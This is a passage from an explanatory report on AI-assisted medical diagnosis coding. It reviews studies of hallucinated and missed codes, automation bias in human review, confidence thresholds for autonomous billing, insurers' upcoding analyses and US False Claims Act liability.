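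With the method, the score on inpatient records from MIMIC-IV fell from 48.8 to 46.1. Shing and colleagues suspect that their questions, designed for short outpatient visits, are poorly suited to long hospital stays. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop at Taitung, which also involved inpatients, comes from coding style. Matching a hospital's style can also reproduce any habit of reporting too much or too little, because the style description is drawn from the hospital's past codes.

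### Hidden diagnoses or hallucinations in Liège

*AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, a conference poster by Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo, compared the codes that hospital coders and Solventum 360, a commercial AI coding system, assigned to the same 18,515 stays from 2025 at the University Hospital of Liège in Belgium. The researchers used each set of codes to work out the diagnosis-related group and severity level for each stay, which together affect how much funding a Belgian hospital receives.

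The AI and human codes led to the same group for 10,312 stays, or 56%. In 2,563 stays, the AI codes gave a higher severity level. Twenty-five professional coders reviewed those stays to decide whether the additional diagnoses were real or hallucinated.

This is the only hospital study here in which people checked an AI system's extra codes for hallucination. The poster describes "many" of the AI's diagnoses as clinically valid but does not give the share that reviewers rejected. If the diagnoses were valid in 90% of the reviewed stays, about 256 stays would have had a severity level that the record did not support. If they were valid in 60%, about 1,025 would have. Heirman and colleagues conclude that AI alone is unreliable and human coding alone is incomplete, and they recommend combining the two.

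The selection of stays also favors the AI system. The reviewers looked only at cases where it had found more than the human coders, so the study could reveal diagnoses that people had missed but not those that the system had missed. The poster reports a 15% gain in the hospital's "justified capacity", which it equates with 7.67 beds. If the average stay of 5.79 days on the poster applies to all 18,515 patients, they filled about 290 beds, and 7.67 is less than 3% of that. The 15% therefore probably refers to the reviewed stays alone.

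A Taiwanese study, *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups*, also compared AI-assisted and manual coding by payment group, using 2,632 discharge records, to find the specialties in which the two agree well enough for a hospital to use the AI. This comparison doesn't show which coding is right when the two differ.

### How well do people catch the errors?

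In both randomized trials, a person chose the final codes. Human review is the usual safeguard against unsupported codes, but reviewers can miss a wrong suggestion that looks right.

Suppose a tool reads the note on the man with the sore knee and suggests M25.561, G20.A1, F02.80, I10 and M10.9, highlighting the word "gout" as evidence for the last one. A careful coder would notice the word "possible" before "gout" and delete M10.9, but a hurried coder would accept it because the code is real, its description is accurate and the highlighted word matches. The tool also misses the man's hypothyroidism. The coder will add E03.9 only after reading the whole note, which takes up the time the tool was supposed to save.

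Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. The evidence on this bias comes from parts of medicine other than coding. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

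| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other experiments found smaller effects. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found that the purest form of automation bias occurred about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make its consequences worse, which is relevant to coding departments with daily targets.

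These percentages may not apply to coders. A coder can compare a code's description with a sentence in the note, which is a more direct check than judging a shadow on an X-ray, but a hospital stay often has a dozen or more codes to check. ProFees is a system for choosing the billing level of a doctor's visit. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025), its developers' paper, warns that the system's gain of more than 30 points in accuracy may itself encourage automation bias.

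One remedy is to have the system give no answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this on clinicians' treatment decisions. On cases the AI got wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time working alone, 50% with the AI's advice, and 55% when the system withheld its uncertain answers. But withholding answers also led clinicians to leave more patients untreated who needed treatment. The equivalent in coding would be fewer unsupported codes but more missed ones.

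### Which records should people review?

Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated how a hospital that cannot review every record might choose which ones to review. They used PLM-ICD's codes for 19,827 stays from MIMIC-IV, and each reviewed stay received the hospital's own codes.

The evaluation used F1 and a payment-weighted error score. For each extra or missed code, the score adds the average payment weight of the stays in which that code occurs. Missed codes count twice as much as extra ones, and the total is multiplied by the payment weight of the stay being coded.

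| Stays that people reviewed | F1 | Reduction in payment-weighted errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.593 | 0% |
| 20%, at random | 0.678 | 20.0% |
| 20%, where the model was least confident | 0.679 | 19.7% |
| 20%, with the highest estimated payment risk | 0.742 | 43.2% |

Sending the least confident cases to people worked no better than choosing cases at random. Chen and colleagues say this is because a model's confidence does not reflect how much money is at stake. This can't fully explain the result, since F1 ignores money and the two methods also tied on F1.

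Selecting stays by payment risk did much better on both measures. The risk score is a sum over all the codes in a stay, so it probably favors long, complicated stays with many codes to correct. Those stays also take longer to review, so reviewing 20% of stays could take well over 20% of the work.

Chen and colleagues also assumed in their simulation that reviewers find every error. When they instead assumed that reviewers miss 30% of errors, the reduction from selecting by payment risk fell from 43.2% to 30.2%. They did not model reviewers who replace a correct code with a wrong one.

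### Sending bills without review

Some companies go further and let the system send a bill without human review if its confidence is above a threshold, which vendors call autonomous coding. In one vendor's description, published by HIT Consultant (2025), a language model codes more than 1,000 charts a minute and a program sends the high-confidence ones "Straight-to-Bill".

The threshold determines how much work the hospital saves and how many errors get through. In this invented example, a system codes 1,000 clinic visits and gets at least one code wrong in 160 of them. Coders review every visit below the threshold and catch half of the errors in those visits.

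| Threshold | Visits billed without review | Wrong bills among those | Wrong bills left after review of the rest | Total wrong bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 (2%) | 77 | 83 |
| 0.90 | 500 | 20 (4%) | 70 | 90 |
| 0.80 | 750 | 60 (8%) | 50 | 110 |
| Bill everything | 1,000 | 160 (16%) | 0 | 160 |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 cuts the error rate among unreviewed bills from 4% to 2%, but coders have to read 200 more visits. The total number of wrong bills falls only from 90 to 83, because the coders miss half of the errors in the visits they review. A hospital therefore needs to know its coders' error rate as well as the system's. If the coders caught every error in those visits, a threshold of 0.95 would leave 6 wrong bills and full review would leave none.

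The share of work a hospital can automate also depends on how good the system is. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) gives figures for deciding how to route MIMIC-IV hospital encounters, a related task that did not involve assigning codes.

| Threshold | Share handled automatically | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34.8% |
| 0.4 | 23% | 64.3% |
| 0.6 | 8% | 86.4% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 93.0% |
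| 0.95 | 0.9% | 98.6% |

The model was right about a third of the time overall, so it could reach nearly 99% accuracy only by leaving more than 99% of the encounters to people. A system with much higher overall accuracy could automate far more of them.

When a language model writes the codes, confidence scores can also fail to reveal a missed condition. Every code on the list may be correct and have a high score, even though the model has overlooked something. With a threshold applied only to the written codes, the bill for the man with the sore knee would go out without E03.9.

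### What companies report

The market for these products is growing quickly. In August 2026, Arintra raised $25 million for an autonomous coding product that connects to Epic, a widely used patient-record system (Fred Pennic, 2026, *Arintra Secures $25M to Scale GenAI Autonomous Medical Coding*). The same month, Oracle Health added automated coding of doctors' fees to its AI assistant in the United States (Jasmine Pennic, 2026, *Oracle Health Launches Automated Coding, Dictation, and AI Chart Review*).

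On October 2, AKASA (2026), which sells AI for hospital billing, announced what it calls the first autonomous platform for coding and documentation. Fred Pennic (2026) reports in *AKASA Launches Autonomous Mid-Cycle AI for Inpatient Coding and CDI* that the platform completes inpatient coding and the related documentation checks in under 90 seconds. If so, it is many times faster than a human coder, but that doesn't show that its codes are accurate. In the Kaohsiung trial, the system that saved the most time was not the most accurate.

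CombineHealth advertises accuracy of "98%+", citing its own case studies as support. It reports this figure for a 400-bed hospital in the US Midwest and for about 1,000 emergency department charts, on which it says its system matched expert coders.

The meaning of 98% depends on what the company counted. If 98% of individual codes are right and the errors are independent, a hospital stay with 15 codes has a 74% chance (0.98¹⁵) of being coded entirely correctly, and an emergency visit with three codes has a 94% chance.

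The figure is also far above the agreement between the two teams that Shing and colleagues compared, even allowing for different measures. A system could match one group of coders that closely if it had learned their conventions, if they had started from its suggestions, or if the scoring rule was lenient. An outside test would have to rule out these explanations, for example by having coders work on the same charts without seeing the AI's answers.

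CombineHealth also reports that the hospital's captured revenue rose by 4% in three months and that the number of claims insurers refused to pay because of the codes fell by 75%. Neither result proves that the codes were right, since an unsupported code can raise a payment and pass an insurer's checks. Insurers complain that AI-assisted coding in general has this problem. Emerson (2026), in *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war*, reports their estimate that AI-assisted coding had added $942 million to costs through 2025.

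Corti evaluated its Symphony system on two public benchmarks and on three sets of real-world records from the United States and Britain, covering inpatient, outpatient and emergency care. The company reports the best results to date in every setting and calls the system "deployment-ready". These tests measure how well Symphony codes existing records, but not how many of its errors a hospital's coders would notice before the bill goes out.

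## What do wrong codes cost, and who answers for them?

Claim checks usually catch a non-existent code before anyone pays, so it mostly wastes time. Real codes used wrongly get through the checks and can change what a hospital earns, leave a false diagnosis in a patient's record and distort health statistics.

Medicare, the US federal insurance program for older and disabled people, checks hospital claims with software called the Medicare Code Editor, which compares each diagnosis code with the list in force when the patient left the hospital. If a claim contains a nonexistent code such as M25.564 or an expired one such as Z68.1, Medicare returns it, and the hospital must correct and resubmit it.

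A slightly wrong code often leaves the payment unchanged. Using M25.562 (left knee pain) instead of M25.561 (right knee pain) would not change the price of the man's clinic visit. But if the clinician had injected his right knee, the insurer might refuse to pay for the injection because the diagnosis on the claim is for the left.

Unsupported codes can raise payments. Suppose the woman with the cough belongs to a Medicare Advantage plan, a private plan that receives a monthly sum from Medicare for each member. Medicare pays more for sicker members, so if her clinic codes her past breast cancer as current (C50.919 instead of Z85.3), her plan can receive more money. *Medicare Advantage Compliance Audit of Specific Diagnosis Codes* (2026), from the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), explains that Medicare relies on the plans to collect these codes from doctors and hospitals.

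A wrong diagnosis code can also stay in the patient's record. A doctor who later reads a mistaken "gout" in a patient's history may blame the next swollen joint on it. In Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026), Vanessa Moldovan of Magical, which sells automation software for healthcare offices, worries that people put too much confidence in AI-generated information that ends up in medical records.

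Missed codes tend to cost the hospital money. HLTH (2026), a health-technology events company, gives the example of mildly low sodium that a doctor notes but nobody codes. Hospitals employ documentation specialists to find such diagnoses, and AI tools now do some of that work. Missed codes can also make a hospital's results look worse, because Medicare takes patients' other illnesses into account when it compares hospitals' death rates.

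### How one extra diagnosis raises a payment

Medicare has 768 diagnosis-related groups (DRGs) for the year that began in October 2026, according to HFMA's *FY 2027 Final IPPS MS-DRG Rate Comparison to FY 2026 Rates*, a spreadsheet from the Healthcare Financial Management Association. Before adjustments for local wages and other factors, the payment for a hospital stay is:

payment = base rate × weight of the DRG

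CMS assigns the same major bowel operations to DRG 329, 330 or 331, depending on the patient's other diagnoses. DRG 329 is for major complications. Ballad Health (2026), a hospital company, lists DRG 330 as bowel surgery with a complication or comorbidity (another illness that makes care more demanding) and DRG 331 as surgery without one.

The base rate for operating costs was $6,752.61 in the year to September 2026, and CMS proposed $6,967.87 for the following year, according to the Wisconsin Hospital Association (2026). The table uses the $6,752.61 rate with invented, rounded weights.

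| DRG | Other diagnoses | Example weight | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 331 | None that count | 1.7 | $11,479 |
| 330 | At least one complication or comorbidity | 2.5 | $16,882 |
| 329 | At least one major complication or comorbidity | 4.8 | $32,413 |

Suppose a surgeon removes part of a woman's colon, and a blood test the next day shows that her hemoglobin has fallen. If the surgeon writes "acute blood loss anemia", the coder can report D62, and the stay moves from DRG 331 to DRG 330. With these weights, Medicare pays $5,402 more. A second diagnosis of the same rank would not raise the payment further.

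As with gout, a blood test alone does not justify the code. Under the Official Guidelines, the condition must also have led to evaluation, treatment, tests, a longer stay, or more nursing care and monitoring. Repeating the blood test to follow the anemia can be enough, even if the woman never needs a transfusion.

### The insurers' analysis

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association (BCBSA) represents 31 independent US insurers that cover more than 100 million people. On September 24, 2026, it published an analysis of hospital claims, which concluded that AI tools were helping hospitals bill for more complex care than they provided. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026, Reuters) reports that the estimated extra cost to its insurers in 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023, was $942 million, or about $9 per member over the two years. Secondary diagnoses accounted for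 $653 million of this, about 70%.

Among patients who had major bowel surgery, diagnoses of partial bowel blockage rose 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and diagnoses of excess acid in the body rose 33%. Anemia diagnoses also rose, but transfusions did not. These growth rates do not show how many patients were involved. For example, an increase from 2.0% to 3.1% of patients would be a rise of 55%. BCBSA notes that such diagnoses can come from "single laboratory values", which makes them easy for software to find.

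An earlier BCBSA study gives more detail. Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, used hospital claims from April 2022 to March 2025 for plans with about 62 million members. They estimated the added spending by asking what the later stays would have cost if the share of complex cases had stayed at its earlier level:

added spending = actual cost of the later stays − their cost with the earlier share of complex cases

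This method separates the effect of coding from that of price increases. But it counts every shift toward complex cases, whether the patients were sicker, the coders were more thorough or the codes were wrong, so it does not estimate what wrong codes cost.

HFMA (2026) reports that the earlier research put the added spending at $663 million for hospital stays and at least $1.67 billion for outpatient care. The September figure covers only hospital stays, and over a different period.

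Complex cases rose from 46.8% to 59.8% of stays at the tenth of hospitals with the largest increase, and from 51.2% to 55.4% at the others. Wennberg and colleagues then compared the use of D62 with the number of transfusions among women who had given birth, grouping hospitals by whether D62 coding had grown by more than 30%.

| Hospitals | D62, spring 2022 | D62, early 2025 | Transfusions, spring 2022 | Transfusions, early 2025 |
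|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth in D62 | 4.0% | 12.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Little or no growth | 7.9% | 8.2% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Hospitals in the first row started at about half the rate of the others, so part of their increase may come from coding anemia that they used to leave uncoded. This explains the rest of the increase less well, because they ended far above the other hospitals. Their transfusions rose by half, while the anemia code became three times as common. Anyone using these claims to study childbirth would conclude that anemia had tripled in some hospitals and hardly changed in others.

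The study also includes one check of patient charts. At one hospital system, the share of maternity stays coded D62 rose from 2.9% to 23.5% between 2022 and 2024. A local Blue Cross insurer reviewed cases with its own obstetrician and found that fewer than 20% met clinical criteria for the condition. This is the study's strongest evidence that codes were wrong, because it comes from a review of patient records. But the reviewer worked with the insurer, the hospital system was an extreme case, and the study does not give the number of charts reviewed.

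### How much of the rise is due to AI?

Neither analysis measures AI's share of the increase. In the earlier study, Wennberg and colleagues grouped hospitals by how fast their coding changed and linked the changes to AI by their timing. Their evidence for the spread of AI tools comes from company announcements and surveys. In one autumn 2024 survey, 45% of 43 nonprofit hospitals were testing or fully using autonomous coding.

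PYMNTS's *Algorithms Now Argue Over Your Medical Bill* reports that the hospitals with the sharp rise in anemia had publicly disclosed using AI. That does not establish whether a tool suggested any of the codes. A better test would compare the change at each hospital after it introduced a tool with the change over the same period at similar hospitals that had not yet introduced one.

Severity was also rising before hospitals had generative AI. Wennberg and colleagues cite research that found the same pattern from 2012 to 2016, and a federal review that found it in Medicare from 2014 to 2019. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, Muoio (2026) reports cautious comments from BCBSA's own staff. Luke Chalker, who leads its data science, said that "multiple factors" contribute. Razia Hashmi, its vice president of clinical affairs, allowed for "an element of correct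 coding" but thinks upcoding (billing for a more serious illness than the patient has) is more likely.

The companies that sell these tools provide clearer evidence that the tools raise payments, because they advertise the increases. Wennberg and colleagues list several examples, which the companies chose themselves. SmarterDx reports finding $11.3 million a year for McLaren Health Care, Arintra reports a 5.1% increase in revenue at Mercyhealth, and Ambience reports a 4% increase in coding complexity at John Muir Health.

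### What hospitals and coding companies reply

The American Hospital Association, which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other healthcare organizations, told CNBC that the September analysis "lacks the context" to judge how the tools affect quality or spending. The association says patients are older and their cases more complex. Its *Fact Sheet* (2026), published a month before the analysis, says that simpler cases have moved to outpatient care, leaving sicker patients in hospital beds, and that changes in coding rules have led to more specific codes.

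The fact sheet supports this by citing a rise of about 5% between 2019 and 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick a hospital's patients are. But CMS's *FY 2027 IPPS Final Rule Home Page* describes the index as based on the DRGs that hospitals billed, and those depend on the codes. If hospitals add more secondary diagnoses, the index rises even when the patients are no sicker. An aging population also doesn't explain why anemia after childbirth tripled at some hospitals and stayed level at others.

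The insurers' comparison with transfusions has a weakness too. Doctors usually reserve transfusions for severe anemia and treat milder cases with iron or repeat the blood test. Flat transfusion rates are therefore evidence against a large increase in severe anemia, but they don't rule out that hospitals have started coding mild anemia that was always there.

LaPointe (2026), in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*, reports that coding companies say their tools correct years of under-documentation and that the billing system is at fault. The low starting rate at the fast-growing maternity hospitals gives their position some support. The insurer's chart review is evidence against it, at least for one hospital system.

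Hospitals earn more when a stay is coded to a higher-paying DRG, and coding companies sell their products partly by promising that extra revenue. Insurers pay the bills, and Elevance Health and Centene have told investors that aggressive coding hurts their results, according to *Payers Blame Aggressive Coding as the AI War Escalates* (Gale, 2025).

In Medicare Advantage, however, insurers are the ones who gain from extra diagnoses. The American Hospital Association cites a 2025 estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. It also cites Aetna's March 2026 agreement to pay $117.7 million to settle federal allegations.

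### Invented, minor or overlooked?

The dispute mixes three situations that look identical on a claim. In each, the woman who had the colon operation has D62 on her bill but no transfusion.

| Situation | What her record shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Invented diagnosis | Her hemoglobin stayed normal, or no clinician diagnosed anemia | Remove the code and repay the difference |
| Real but minor diagnosis | The surgeon diagnosed mild anemia and repeated the test, but did little else | Change what Medicare or the insurer pays for it |
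| Real diagnosis that coders used to overlook | The surgeon diagnosed anemia and treated it with iron | None, since the earlier payments were too low |

Only the first is a hallucination. The second may follow every coding rule and still raise spending without improving care. Bot Mutiny quotes Christopher Whaley, a health economist at Brown University, who told CNBC that many of the added diagnoses are legitimate and had been missed, while others "clinically just don't really matter". The Liège reviewers had to read records to tell real diagnoses from hallucinated ones, and resolving the American dispute requires the same work on a much larger scale.

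An invented diagnosis can also begin before coding. Some hospitals use ambient tools, which record the conversation between doctor and patient and draft the note. If a draft includes an anemia that nobody diagnosed and the doctor signs it, a coder who follows the rules will report it as D62, and the code will match the false note. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Why AI in medical billing matters for health care costs* warns that once a hospital deletes the recording, it is hard to check what the doctor and patient said.

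### Who is responsible in the United States

The hospital or clinic that submits a claim is responsible for its codes, including those that software chose. Federal regulations under HIPAA, the 1996 health insurance law, require providers to use ICD-10-CM codes that were valid when the patient received care. The American Hospital Association acknowledges in a fact sheet that providers have "legal, ethical and contractual obligations" to code appropriately and calls human validation essential.

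For claims on federal programs such as Medicare and Medicaid, the main law is the False Claims Act. It applies to anyone who knowingly submits a false claim or causes someone else to submit one. A person acts knowingly in any of these cases:

- They actually know that the information is false.
- They deliberately avoid finding out whether it is true.
- They act in reckless disregard of whether it is true.

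Under the False Claims Act, the government does not have to prove an intent to defraud. A court can order the defendant to pay three times the government's loss, plus a penalty of more than $14,000 for each false claim. An honest mistake does not violate the Act. In a 2023 case against the grocery and pharmacy company SuperValu, the Supreme Court held that the test is what defendants knew and believed when they submitted the claims.

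If a hospital sends AI-coded bills without reviewing each one, but tests the system first, checks samples and corrects the errors it finds, an occasional wrong code, such as M10.9 for a patient without gout, is probably a mistake. But if its samples show that the system regularly codes diagnoses no clinician made, and it keeps sending the bills, the government could argue that the hospital knew some of them were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were. The vendor's advertised accuracy would be a weak defense against the hospital's own test results.

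Providers must report and return a Medicare overpayment within 60 days of identifying it, even if it resulted from an honest mistake. Since January 2025, Medicare has used the False Claims Act's definition of "knowingly" to decide when a provider has identified an overpayment, and it allows up to 180 days for a good-faith investigation. A provider that knowingly keeps the money can become liable under the Act, even if the original error was innocent.

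The Act generally doesn't cover bills to private insurers, such as the commercial claims in the study by Wennberg and colleagues. Those insurers rely mostly on their contracts with hospitals and on refusing or reducing payments. The hospital association complains that some insurers cut payments automatically without reading the patient's record. Chalker replies that a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial by a Blue Cross company.

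A software company can be liable too, because the False Claims Act covers those who cause a false claim. In 2017 eClinicalWorks, which sells electronic health records software, agreed to pay $155 million after the Justice Department alleged that it had misrepresented its product and so caused customers to submit false claims for federal incentive payments. That case did not involve AI or diagnosis codes.

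States can also pursue AI vendors under consumer law. In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose AI summarizes hospital records, over its advertised rate of severe hallucinations. The company denied wrongdoing and agreed to disclose more about how it measures accuracy.

### Medicare audits

Medicare pays most claims without looking at the patient's record and checks some of them later. Its recovery auditors are private companies that keep a share of the money they recover. They can request the record of a hospital stay and decide whether the codes and the DRG were right. If the record doesn't support D62, they can move the woman's stay back to DRG 331 and have Medicare take back the difference. The hospital can appeal.

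The inspector general also audits Medicare Advantage insurers. In these audits, the insurer has to answer for the codes it passes on, even though doctors and hospitals assigned them. In March 2026 the inspector general published an audit of Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama, one of a series on diagnoses with a high risk of miscoding.

In early 2026 CMS asked for comments on possible new regulations against suspicious billing, and the American Hospital Association (2026) responded in March. In September CMS administrator Mehmet Oz warned that AI would "turbocharge" medical billing and raise costs in the short term, though he expects long-term savings (Hughes, 2026).
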